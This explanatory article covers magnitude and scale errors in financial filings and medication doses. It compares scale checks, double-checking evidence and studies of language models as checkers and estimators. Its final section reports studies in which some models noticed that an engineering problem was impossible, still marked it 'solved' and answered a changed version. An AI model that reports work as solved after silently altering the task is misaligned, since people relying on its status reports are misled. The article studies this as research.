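Limits on plausible values work less well for company accounts than for drug doses, because one company may be worth a million times as much as another. But an amount in a financial report usually appears on the printed page, in the machine-readable data and again in the next year's report, so software can often find a wrong scale by comparing these copies.

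### Where the scale is written

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) reprints a debt table from a company's annual report. The column is headed "Amount ($)" and the total is 3,540,009. The amounts are in thousands, so the company owed $3.54 billion, but the words "in thousands" appear only in the sentence above the table. A model that receives the table without that sentence would probably report $3.54 million.

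The scale can be in several places, and each has its own typical mistake:

| Where the scale is | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Heading or sentence above the table | "in thousands" | Reading the cell alone, which loses three zeros |
| Heading with an exception | "in millions, except per share amounts" | Turning earnings of $3.13 a share into $3.13 million |
| Currency label | "US$m" | Keeping the dollars and dropping the "m", which loses six zeros |
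| Footnote | "2023 figures are in thousands" | Using one scale for every column |
| Scale attribute in an XBRL tag | scale="6" | Leaving it out, or entering the wrong power of ten |

Checking that a column adds up doesn't reveal a lost scale. The six amounts in the debt table add up to exactly 3,540,009, whether they are in dollars or thousands of dollars. Ratios don't reveal the error either. The benchmark's question about this table is what share of the debt falls due in 2011, and the answer is 338,501 ÷ 3,540,009, or 9.562%, under either reading. A tester therefore has to ask for some amounts written out in full.

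Systems that search long filings can separate a number from the heading that gives its scale, because they cut each document into passages and show the model only a few. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) describe a system with passages of about 220 words. They leave tables out of the passages and plan to take the numbers from XBRL data, which holds each amount in full. This would avoid the missing heading but copy any mistake in the company's tags.

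When a model has to read a table, it can fill in a form like the one for drug doses, with an extra entry for the scale. If the model finds no scale, a person looks at the table.

### Percentages and basis points

Interest rates can also be misread at the wrong scale. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so reading 40 basis points as 40% makes the number a hundred times too large. A rise from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or 100 basis points, but also an increase of 25 percent.

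The effect on the final answer can be much smaller. One question in *FinanceReasoning* asks for the price of a bond that pays €1,000 in two years. The interest rate is 8% in the first year and either 10% or 6% in the second, with equal probability. Investors also require an extra 40 basis points in the second year, so the price is the average of 1,000 ÷ 1.104 and 1,000 ÷ 1.064, divided by 1.08.

| How someone reads "40 basis points" | Price of the bond | Error in the price |
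|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (correct) | €854.47 | None |
| 4% | €826.98 | 3% too low |
| 40% | €625.74 | 27% too low |

A limit on the bond's extra interest would catch the hundredfold error, because no ordinary bond pays an extra 40 percentage points. Checking only the bond's price could easily miss even an error that large.

### Scale errors in company filings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has published examples of scale errors that people made in official filings. Two concern public float, the market value of the shares that company insiders don't hold. Companies give this figure on the cover of their annual report and again in the XBRL data.

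The SEC's *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019) describes a company whose public float was $800 million in its report but $8 billion in its data, a log error of +1. Such errors continued in reports for fiscal 2024, according to an SEC email shared in July 2025 by XBRL US (2025), the American branch of the organisation behind the XBRL format. One company's public float was $78 million in its report but $78 in its data, a log error of −6.

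The SEC doesn't explain how either error happened, but a missing or wrong scale attribute could have caused either one. In the version of XBRL that puts tags inside the readable report, leaving out scale="6" turns a printed "78" into $78, and entering 7 instead of 6 turns "800" into $8 billion. The standard checks won't catch these errors. As XBRL International explains, software rejects a sum of money in kilometres because the unit doesn't fit, but it accepts $78 as a valid amount. The standard also can't force companies to use a particular scale.

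These errors matter to anyone who uses the data to sort companies. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) lists the SEC's size categories, which depend partly on public float and have cut-offs at $75 million and $700 million. A float of $78 million is just above the lower cut-off, but $78 is far below it. The $8 billion error leaves the company in the same category, though it would badly distort an investor's calculations.

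The SEC has also found scale errors in share counts. A company reports its number of outstanding shares on the cover of its filing and on the balance sheet, usually for dates a few weeks apart. The SEC's *Scaling Errors Between Entity Common Stock Shares Outstanding and Common Stock Shares* (2020) treats a difference of more than a hundredfold between the two numbers as a likely scale error, unless the company has restructured its shares. Some companies had three extra zeros in one of the numbers.

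A hundredfold threshold catches those zeros and rarely raises a false alarm, even after a 20-for-1 share split between the two dates. It misses tenfold errors and any error that appears in both numbers. None of the three notices gives the number of wrong filings, so they show that scale errors persist but not how common they are.

### Testing a published rule on these examples

XBRL US publishes open data-quality rules. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026), an entry in a contest built on these rules, describes them as flagging numbers that break expected accounting relationships, such as a breakdown that doesn't match its total. One rule, DQC_0222, checks for scale errors in public float. It took effect in December 2025, after both of the SEC's examples.

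According to XBRL US's *Scaling Error in EntityPublicFloat* (2025), the rule flags a standard company's public float if it is below $1 million or above $10 trillion. For a small business, the limits are $1,000 and $250 million. The next table applies these limits to the SEC's two examples and three invented ones.

| True public float | Value in the data | Standard company | Small business |
|---|---|---|---|
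| $78 million (SEC, 2025) | $78 | Flagged | Flagged |
| $800 million (SEC, 2019) | $8 billion | Passes these limits | Not applicable |
| $78 million | $78,000 | Flagged | Passes |
| $5 billion | $5 million | Passes | Not applicable |
| $50 million | $500 million | Passes | Flagged, unless revenue is under $100 million |

The standard limits are seven orders of magnitude apart, so they mainly catch the largest errors. If a company leaves six zeros off its reported float, the rule flags the result for any true float below $1 trillion, which covers nearly every company. If three zeros are missing, the rule flags the result only when the true float is below $1 billion, and if one is missing, only when it is below $10 million.

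The rule has another test that might catch the $8 billion figure. It can flag a standard company's float above $2.5 billion if the company's revenue is typical of a much smaller company. XBRL US's description gives no revenue figure for this test, so it is unclear whether the test would flag the SEC's example.

The rule also makes an exception for small businesses with revenue below $100 million, allowing a float between $250 million and $700 million, because a young company can be worth far more than its revenue. As a result, the rule would not catch a true float between $25 million and $70 million that was overstated tenfold.

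### Comparisons that would catch the $8 billion

A narrower limit would raise false alarms for companies that really are worth $8 billion. Comparing the figure with other facts about the same company works better. For example, if a company has 50 million shares at $20 each and insiders hold a fifth of them, its public float is about $800 million. If last year's float was $700 million, a figure of $8 billion this year is probably ten times too high.

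| Compare $8 billion with | Value | Result | When the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The printed report | $800 million | 10 times too high | The report has the same error |
| All shares × price | $1 billion | Impossible, because the float is only part of this | The share count has extra zeros too |
| Last year's float | $700 million | 11 times higher | The company made the same error last year, or its value really did jump |

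The best check is to compare the float with the figure in the printed report, since the two should be identical apart from rounding. A useful second check is to multiply the number of shares by the share price, because the float can't exceed the value of all the shares on the same day. The price must be from the date of the float, which for an annual report is the end of the company's second quarter. The share count on the cover is from a later date, so the check should allow for newly issued shares.

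Software that checks a model's figures against a source document must convert both amounts to plain dollars before comparing them. *Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) describes a system that checked whether the numbers in a model's answer appeared in the source documents. It flagged answers that gave "$394.3 billion" where the document had "$394,300 million". Each false alarm made the model try again, and the second attempt could introduce a new error. Removing the check raised the system's score from 31% to 32%, a difference small enough to be chance.

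A figure also has to be checked against a source that the model didn't use for its answer. Rajpurohit and colleagues changed one figure in each of 60 passages from company filings and asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, about them. Checking the answers against the altered passages caught 35% of the wrong ones, while checking them against the originals caught 77%. The planted errors changed the figures by only 18–27%, so the experiment doesn't measure how well either check catches order-of-magnitude errors. But the same problem would apply to them, because an answer copied from an altered passage matches that passage however large the error is.

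A figure can also have the correct scale but belong to the wrong company. In a trial of the full FinVeriQA system, an answer about NVIDIA passed the number check even though it used sample figures for AMD.

### What finance benchmarks report

Recent finance benchmarks give little evidence of how often models get the scale wrong, because they usually count scale errors together with others. *FinChain* (2025) reports unit or precision errors on 1.5% of 200 questions for GPT-5-mini and 6% for Mathstral, the worst of six models. At most three of GPT-5-mini's answers could therefore have had a scale error counted in this category. The paper's example of a unit or precision error is a rounding mistake, in which the model used 175 credits instead of 175.5.

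*Fin-RATE* tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about SEC filings. Even when the models received the right passages, the best scores were 57.5% for questions about one document (human experts scored 92.4%), 43.6% for comparing companies (experts 82.7%) and 43.5% for following one company over several years (experts 85.9%).

Jiang and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes into 13 types, one of which, "units and scales", also includes wrong currencies and ratios mistaken for amounts. They used three models to do the sorting and counted an error type if any one of them named it, so the counts are probably too high. Much of the gap between models and experts has causes other than unit and scale errors. For questions spanning several years, 35% of the errors came from misunderstanding the question.

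Tang and colleagues examined 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. They attributed 32 to calculation, 21 to the wrong formula, 20 to misunderstanding the problem and 7 to copying the wrong number. They mention unit conversions and percentage formats as calculation problems but don't count them separately. Errors from dropping an "in thousands" label could also have been counted as copying errors.

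FinVeriQA's tests show the size of the errors more clearly, though mostly for small models. On 100 financial calculations, Mistral-7B got 29% right and the newer Ministral 3 8B got 72%. GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, answered 49 of 50 correctly, and Python got all 100 right. Many of Mistral-7B's errors were wrong signs or wrong percentages, but it once gave earnings of $3.13 per share as $0.32, about a tenth of the correct figure.

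Rajpurohit and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for ten current share prices without giving it any market data. It put Amazon at $3,400 instead of $254.21, which is 13 times too high. The model had probably reproduced a real price from before Amazon split its shares. It put Tesla at $1 instead of $407.43, which is about 407 times too low but counts as an error of only 100% in the paper's percentages. When given the live prices, the model copied all ten correctly.

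### Scoring rules that hide lost zeros

A benchmark can also mark a scale error as correct. To treat "3 million" and "3,000 thousands" as equal, the scoring program in *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also compares numbers after multiplying or dividing them by 100, 1,000 or a million. As described in the paper, the program would accept $78 for $78 million. A separate grading model scores numerical correctness and might catch the error, but the program's own accuracy figures would still count the answer as correct.

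Other benchmarks handle scale differently. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, instruct a grading model to accept equal amounts in different units, such as "$1.5 billion" and "1,500 million". Under the stricter rule in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026), an answer in billions to a question that asks for millions normally gets no marks for units, even when the amount is right. The table applies the three rules to a question that asks for an amount in millions and has a right answer of $78 million.

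| Answer | *FINLFQA*'s program | *FinRetrieval* | *Robust Hierarchical Structures* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $78 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects the scale |
| $0.078 billion | Accepts | Accepts | Normally rejects the scale |
| $780 million | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects the amount |

*FINLFQA*'s program accepts the millionfold error and rejects the tenfold one, while DQC_0222 does the reverse. *FinRetrieval*'s rule is the most useful for measuring magnitude errors because it penalises wrong amounts but not different ways of writing the right amount. Strict marking makes sense when other software will read the answer and needs it in millions.

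Tang and colleagues found that some older finance benchmarks ignored units and signs. They rewrote unclear questions to state the unit and format, corrected wrong answer keys and cut the permitted error to 0.2%. DeepSeek-R1's score on one of these benchmarks, FinanceMath, rose from 71.0% to 83.5%, evidently because the clearer questions and corrected key raised it more than the stricter marking lowered it.

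A benchmark's choice of data can also hide scale errors. Kim and Huang built their 500 questions from the database of their employer, the financial data company Daloopa. They left out values that software had tagged without human review, because those values had more errors and inconsistent units. This makes the answer key reliable, but a firm that uses unreviewed values would see more scale errors than the benchmark suggests.

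*FinVerBench* (2026) is better suited to measuring detection because it plants errors of controlled sizes in data from real annual reports and tests whether models notice them. A firm could do the same with its own reports, using errors by factors of 10, 1,000 and a million. It should sometimes alter a single figure and sometimes a whole table, since a table still adds up when every figure is wrong by the same factor.

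### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the dollar amount, according to final notices from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority (2024). Each unit was a basket of shares worth roughly $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, a log error of +3.9.

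The system displayed 711 warnings in a pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling. Hard limits then blocked $255 billion of the order, but the other $189 billion went to a program that sells shares gradually over the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader intended, by the time the trader cancelled the order. Two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

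Citigroup had no hard limit that would have rejected the entire basket. Limits on parts of an order can let an enormous total through. If a basket contained 300 different shares, each with a limit of $1 billion, an order for almost $300 billion could pass. A single warning showing the intended $58 million beside the calculated $444 billion would also have been much harder to miss than a list of 711 warnings.

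The same mistake had inflated every line in the basket, including those below the limit, so the whole order should have been blocked, not just part of it. Figures in a financial table also share a scale. If one of them fails a check because a model missed the heading "in thousands", the software should hold every figure under that heading until someone has read the heading.

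## Having a second person or model check the number

Most of the defences so far end by sending a suspicious number to a person. Many hospitals also have a second person check certain doses even when nothing looks wrong. The second check adds less if the second checker tends to miss the same errors as the first.

### Why independence matters

The share of errors that gets past two checkers is:

missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

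Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 10% of the errors the first missed, so 1% of all errors pass both. If the second instead misses half of the errors the first missed, 5% pass both. The second check still halves the errors left after the first, but five times as many get through as when the misses are independent.

Adding more checkers helps little when they all rely on the same information. If seven independent checks each missed 10% of errors, only one error in ten million would get past all of them. But the dalteparin overdose got past seven checks that all used the same prescribing system.

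A second check can also weaken the first, because people may look less carefully when they know someone else will look too. If the first checker therefore misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, and the second checker misses half of those, 10% of errors get through, the same as with one careful checker.

HSIB calls a double-check independent if two people check separately without sharing information. It calls the check primed if they work together, or if one suggests what the other should find. A nurse who asks a colleague "Can you check this 50 mL of paracetamol?" has primed the colleague with the answer.

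### Reading the answer or working it out again

For the 8 kg infant in the earlier example, who is due 120 mg of paracetamol, a second person could check the dose in three ways. The quickest is to compare the syringe with the order. A more thorough way is to repeat the calculation from the inputs the first person wrote down. The most thorough is to take the weight from the scale, the dose per kilogram from the dosing guide and the strength from the bottle, and work out the dose before looking at the first answer. The table assumes the checker makes no new mistakes.

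| What went wrong | Dose ordered | Compare syringe with order | Repeat the sum from written inputs | Start again from the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal slip in the sum | 1,200 mg | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| 17.6 lb written down as 17.6 kg | 264 mg | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Daily total of 60 mg/kg written down as a single dose | 480 mg | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Faulty scale shows twice the true weight | 240 mg | Misses | Misses | Misses |

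A second model can check the number in the same ways as a second person. Its prompt can include the first model's answer and ask whether it is right, but seeing that answer primes the check. If the prompt contains only the patient's notes and the question, the second model has to produce its own number, which software can compare with the first.

### What double-checking achieves in hospitals

Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies of community pharmacies in which double checks found errors in 2.6–4.2% of cases, about half of them potentially significant. These figures show that second checks catch real errors, but researchers have to plant errors or watch staff at work to measure how many the checks miss.

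The evidence from such research is thin. Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant effect, and one reported only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to say whether two checkers are better than one. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, makes a stronger claim, citing the 2019 review as showing that double-checking is not effective.

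The largest study of children's wards, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), came after the earlier review. Trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's chart. The table shows the results beside those of two trials from the earlier review.

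| Setting | One checker | Two checkers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian geriatric wards, 129,234 doses | 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses | 2.12 per 1,000 | Relied partly on voluntary reports |
| Simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, planted wrong dose | 9% noticed it | 33% noticed it | Each group gave a different drug |
| Sydney, double-check required, 3,563 doses | 71 errors per 100 doses | 72 per 100 | Only 231 doses without a full double-check |
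| Sydney, double-check optional, 1,577 doses | 37 errors per 100 doses | 29 per 100 | Nurses chose which doses to check |

The Sydney rates are high because they count departures from the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy as well as from the order, though they exclude wrong timing. Most of these errors were minor, and the rates do not show how well a second nurse catches tenfold errors.

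The hospital's policy called for independent checks and included a flow chart of the steps. Of the 3,563 doses for which the policy required a double-check, nurses did an independent check for only 36 (1%) and a primed check for 92.5%. The study therefore suggests that primed checks add little, but it doesn't show whether independent ones work. Even for primed checks, the result is compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of an error to a one-fifth increase.

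Optional checks look better, and much of the difference is in dose errors, which occurred at a rate of 17 per 100 doses with a second check and 29 per 100 without. Nurses may check more attentively when they choose to ask for help. But the doses they chose to have checked may also have differed from the rest in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

Each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Westbrook and colleagues estimate that the whole hospital spent 133 nurse-hours a day on required checks, at a cost of about A$2.7 million a year.

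Nurses also tend to skip the step that would catch a tenfold error. Koyama and colleagues describe a British children's hospital where staff double-checked 11 of the 15 steps in giving a medicine at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which staff had to find hazards and give an opioid. Participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The dosage check was the most common, at 48%.

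A second person can check the step that contains an error and still miss it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but didn't notice the mistake.

A second nurse can also talk the first out of a justified doubt. In the simulation with the planted wrong dose, some nurses voiced concern, but their partners falsely reassured them.

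*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse as practical obstacles. ISMP, a US medication-safety institute, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agrees that good studies are scarce but still defends independent checks when hospitals use them selectively. That seems reasonable for a few high-risk drugs, where nurses might have time to recalculate each dose. Requiring a second signature for most doses has much weaker support.

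### Models as checkers of human work

*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025) tested four AI products on 60 invented cases of children receiving medicines. Half the cases contained one error each: 12 had a wrong dose, 8 a wrong frequency and 10 a wrong drug. The prompt asked whether each case contained a medication error and, if so, what it was. The table gives the results in English.

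| Product | Errors caught, out of 30 (sensitivity) | False alarms, out of 30 correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 29 (97%) | 7 (23%) |
| GPT-5 | 27 (90%) | 8 (27%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 (90%) | 11 (37%) |
| GPT-4o | 22 (73%) | 6 (20%) |

According to the paper's text, Gemini caught 29 errors, but its total of 46 correct answers implies 27. The paper breaks down the results by branch of medicine rather than by type of error, so they don't show how many of the 12 wrong doses the products caught.

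In practice, errors are much rarer than one case in two, so a far higher proportion of a hospital's alarms would be false. The next table applies Copilot's rates to two other settings. The 13% is an estimate, cited by HSIB, of the share of children's prescriptions that contain an error of any kind. The last row uses the earlier example of five magnitude errors in 10,000 doses.

| Setting | Errors present | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
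|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 test cases | 30 | 29 | 7 | 81% |
| 1,000 prescriptions for children | 130 | 126 | 203 | 38% |
| 10,000 doses, magnitude errors only | 5 | 4.8 | 2,332 | 0.2% |

A pharmacist would have to read almost 500 flags to find each magnitude error. The wider of the two range limits in the earlier example caught four of the five errors with only ten false alarms. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms than these products from 2025, but real notes are messier than the test cases, which were complete and contained at most one error each.

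The study also gives a rough idea of whether different models miss the same errors. In 23 of the 60 cases, all four products answered correctly in both English and Arabic. Based on the published accuracy and agreement figures, this would have happened in only about 12 cases if their mistakes had been unrelated, so some cases were evidently hard for several products. Two of the products may also have shared a model, because Microsoft had upgraded Copilot to GPT-5 that month. A hospital that buys a second product as an independent check should find out which model it uses.

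Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested a model as an assistant to pharmacists. They wrote 40 complex cases covering 16 medical and surgical specialties and containing 91 prescribing errors. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A finding counted as correct only if it identified the problem and proposed an acceptable remedy.

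| | Model alone | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 51% | 46% | 61% |
| Flags that were real errors | 35% | 52% | 57% |
| Errors capable of serious harm found | 52% | About 44% | 66% |

The combination did best on all three measures, but the overall difference in accuracy between the three arrangements was not statistically significant. Pharmacists working alone did better on dosing problems, which include wrong frequency and duration as well as wrong amounts. They got 52% right, compared with 43% for pharmacists who had the model's output. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had not learned from carefully selected, up-to-date dosing guidelines and that practice differs between hospitals.

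The design may also have contributed, because pharmacists received the model's opinion along with the case. A confident but wrong remark about a dose could have led a pharmacist to drop a correct objection. Asking pharmacists to write down their own answers before seeing the model's would test this explanation.

Good advice does not help if clinicians ignore it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in which a model raised a red alert when it judged something in a clinician's notes to be wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the model's output mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 284. The trial found no evidence that the system improved the use of antibiotics.

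### Asking the same model again

It takes fewer resources to ask one model the same question several times and look for disagreement. Atta-Duncan tested three ways of doing this on 120 of the word problems described earlier, each time collecting three answers per problem from each of the same five systems. The first method repeated the question unchanged, the second reworded it, and the third restated its quantities as fractions, percentages or smaller units. Atta-Duncan ran the second and third with and without randomness in the model's choice of words, which gave 1,200 sets of three answers for each of those two methods.

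Restating the quantities produced 122 sets in which the answers disagreed, compared with 15 for rewording. One of those 122 disagreements was a useful warning of a wrong answer, and the rest were false alarms. Whenever all three answers agreed, they were right. But the models made too few errors on these problems for the experiment to rank the methods. A useful comparison would need problems that the models often get wrong.

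The restatements probably caused many of the disagreements. Mistral Small 4 often failed problems like the carpenter's only when the lengths were in centimetres, so asking it in both units would flag an answer that was right the first time.

Repeating a question also won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, as models tended to do in the opioid conversions described earlier, because the wrong answers will agree with each other.

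### The black plastic error

In 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household items, including kitchen utensils. The researchers estimated that a person using such utensils could take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one flame retardant. They compared this with a US reference dose, the daily amount considered safe, of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60 kg adult the sum is:

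60 kg × 7,000 ng/kg = 420,000 ng

The paper gave the safe amount as 42,000, so the estimated intake appeared to be 83% of it, when it was really 8%. The authors and the journal's reviewers missed the error, although both inputs were in the paper and the multiplication takes seconds. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, noticed it after the findings had made news around the world. The authors corrected the figure and said their overall conclusion stood.

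Repeating the calculation would have caught this error, but few of the other defences would have. The units were right, 42,000 nanograms is not an absurd amount, and the wrong figure fitted the argument around it, so a reviewer who read the paragraph for sense had no reason to question it.

The case led volunteers to start the Black Spatula Project, which uses language models to look for errors in research papers. Another project, YesNoError, soon applied the same idea to tens of thousands of papers. *Nature* reported in March 2025 that the Black Spatula Project's system was wrong about 10% of the time. Nick Brown, a research-integrity specialist, looked at 40 papers that YesNoError had flagged and found that 14 of the flags were false alarms. An expert has to read each flag, and a false accusation can damage a researcher's reputation.

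False alarms are hard to avoid in long papers. If a model wrongly objects to one correct number in 1,000, it will raise at least one false alarm in 26% of error-free papers that contain 300 numbers. For errors like this one, it would be safer to have the model find each calculation that a paper states in full and have ordinary software recompute it. The software would not object to a correct product, though the model could still pair the wrong numbers.

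### Arranging a second check for a model's answer

A hospital can arrange an independent check more easily when a model calculates doses than when nurses do, because software can withhold the first answer from the second checker. The second calculation should start from the patient's notes and the doctor's order. It could use a model from another company to find the inputs and a separately written calculator to compute the dose. At the prices Nusrat paid, a second model's answer would cost between half a cent and two cents.

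Software then compares the two results. It could hold any dose for which they differ by more than a factor of 1.5, which would allow for rounding and still catch a tenfold error in either answer. For the 3.2 kg newborn, if the first system gives 6 mL/h and the second gives 0.6 mL/h, the ratio is 10 and the software holds the dose. If both systems make the same mistake, or the notes give the baby's weight as 32 kg, the answers will agree and the dose will go through, so the range limits are still needed.

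When the two answers differ, a pharmacist should work out the dose before seeing either. A pharmacist who sees both first may be tempted to pick the more familiar one, which could be wrong.

The hospital should also measure how often both systems miss the same error. It can plant 200 errors of the kinds it is worried about, some in the calculations and some in the notes, and record which ones each system misses. Suppose the first misses 20 and the second catches ten of those. Then both systems missed 5% of the planted errors, and the second missed 50% of the errors the first missed. Because that 50% is based on only 20 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the hospital would need a larger test before relying on it.

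## Teaching models to judge whether a number is plausible

Someone who has worked with drug doses for years can often tell that a number is wrong before checking it. A model that could do the same would stop some magnitude errors before they reached a range check or a second checker. It would have to estimate the answer, notice when a number conflicts with that estimate, and act on it.

For the 8 kg infant, the model would need to know that a paracetamol dose should be near 100 mg, notice that 1,200 mg is far above that, and refuse to pass the number on. Any of these steps can fail on its own. In the dalteparin case, a nurse noticed a "whacking" dose and looked it up, but the girl still received it.

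### Rough estimates

Researchers test rough estimation with Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters 529 of these questions, about 350 times each, with reasoning modes switched off. Depending on the model, a single answer was within half an order of magnitude of the truth on 12–34% of the questions and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30–63%.

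All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about two million. On the fitted trend, a model's estimate for a true value of 100 would be 8 to 120 times too high. This pattern explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average error from question to question.

These estimates are too rough to catch a tenfold error. With these models, a check that flagged every number more than half an order of magnitude from the model's own estimate would flag 66–88% of the correct numbers. Doses should be easier to estimate, because models have been trained on dosing guides and usual doses vary less than the answers to Fermi questions. The test also left out the strongest current models, which may estimate much better.

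Asking the same model many times and averaging hardly helps. The error of each answer has two parts:

log error = the model's average log error on that question + random variation

Averaging repeated answers reduces only their random variation. For a typical model, the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance, so by the formula given earlier for repeated questions, 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by at least 74% if the answers to each question had been centred on the truth.

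Debate, in which copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own, made the copies agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their error was only about 2% lower than a single answer's. Revising without seeing other answers worked at least as well. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and no mixture of models was more accurate than its best member.

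An imprecise estimate could still be useful if the model knew how imprecise it was. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked several small models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. On average the ranges contained it about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges did no better when it claimed more confidence:

| Confidence requested | Ranges containing the truth | Ranges built from the model's probabilities |
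|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers built the ranges from the probabilities the model gave each possible power of ten, instead of asking it for a range. They also measured how far the truth fell outside the model's ranges on questions with known answers, then widened every new range by enough to cover 99% of those misses. This brought coverage close to 99%, and it should keep working as long as new questions resemble the old ones.

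A range that contains the truth may still be too wide to catch an error. A correction that widened a range by four orders of magnitude at each end would turn 1,000 to 100,000 into 0.1 to 1 billion. A range can expose a tenfold error in either direction only if it extends less than one order of magnitude above and below the true value.

### Noticing a change partway through a solution

*Fragile Thoughts* tested whether models detect a flaw in work they have to continue. The researchers gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school maths problems and asked them to finish each one. In one version they switched the unit partway through, and in another they gave a calculation a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Each version used 100 problems, and each model also finished the same problems from the unaltered steps.

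| Model | Accuracy, original steps | Unit switched | Accuracy, original steps | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% | 98% | 73% |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% | 80% | 22% |
| Average of 13 models | 94.8% | 86.2% | 96.4% | 78.4% |

In one problem, a student had 3 hours for homework, and the altered step expressed this as 10,800 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 180 minutes instead and finished correctly. In another, someone washed 16 batches of windows at 10 minutes a batch, and the altered step gave the total as 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o mini calculated 160 minutes itself, then converted that to seconds and answered 9600, although the question asked for minutes.

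These results are weak evidence about whether models notice unit errors, because the altered steps in both examples are true. Three hours is 10,800 seconds, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the figure as incorrect. The test mostly measures whether a model returns to the unit used in the question, and some questions didn't specify a unit for the answer. Among the unit results, the paper marks only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini as statistically significant. The factor in the printed examples was also usually 60, which is large but not a power of ten.

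The wrong results were real errors, and the larger models mostly handled them. Given the step $40 − $7 = $89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used $33. But a model can catch that error by redoing the subtraction, without any sense of how large the answer should be. Recalculating won't help when a number comes with no calculation, such as a wrong weight in a patient's notes.

### Models that state a flaw and still answer

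Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested what models do after noticing a conflict. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The problems in each pair differed in one value or assumption, which made one of them physically impossible. Two independent programs checked every answer. Yang and Wang didn't warn the models that a problem could be flawed, but they required each reply to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". They counted a reply as a rejection if it gave "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

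In one flawed problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads make the left end lift by 3.49 mm, but the problem says that a gauge measured it moving down by 2.84 mm. Four models handled the contradiction in four ways:

| Model | What it did with the gauge reading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Built its answer on the reading | Solved |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down | Solved |
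| Claude Fable 5.1 | Pointed out the contradiction, then ignored the reading | Solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | Calculated the lift and rejected the problem | Cannot solve |

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 they were given in total. In all 12 replies, the model stated the flaw but still reported "solved", and in 11 it answered a corrected version of the problem. Eight of those 11 concerned the beam and its gauge, where ignoring one odd reading is a natural way to repair the problem.

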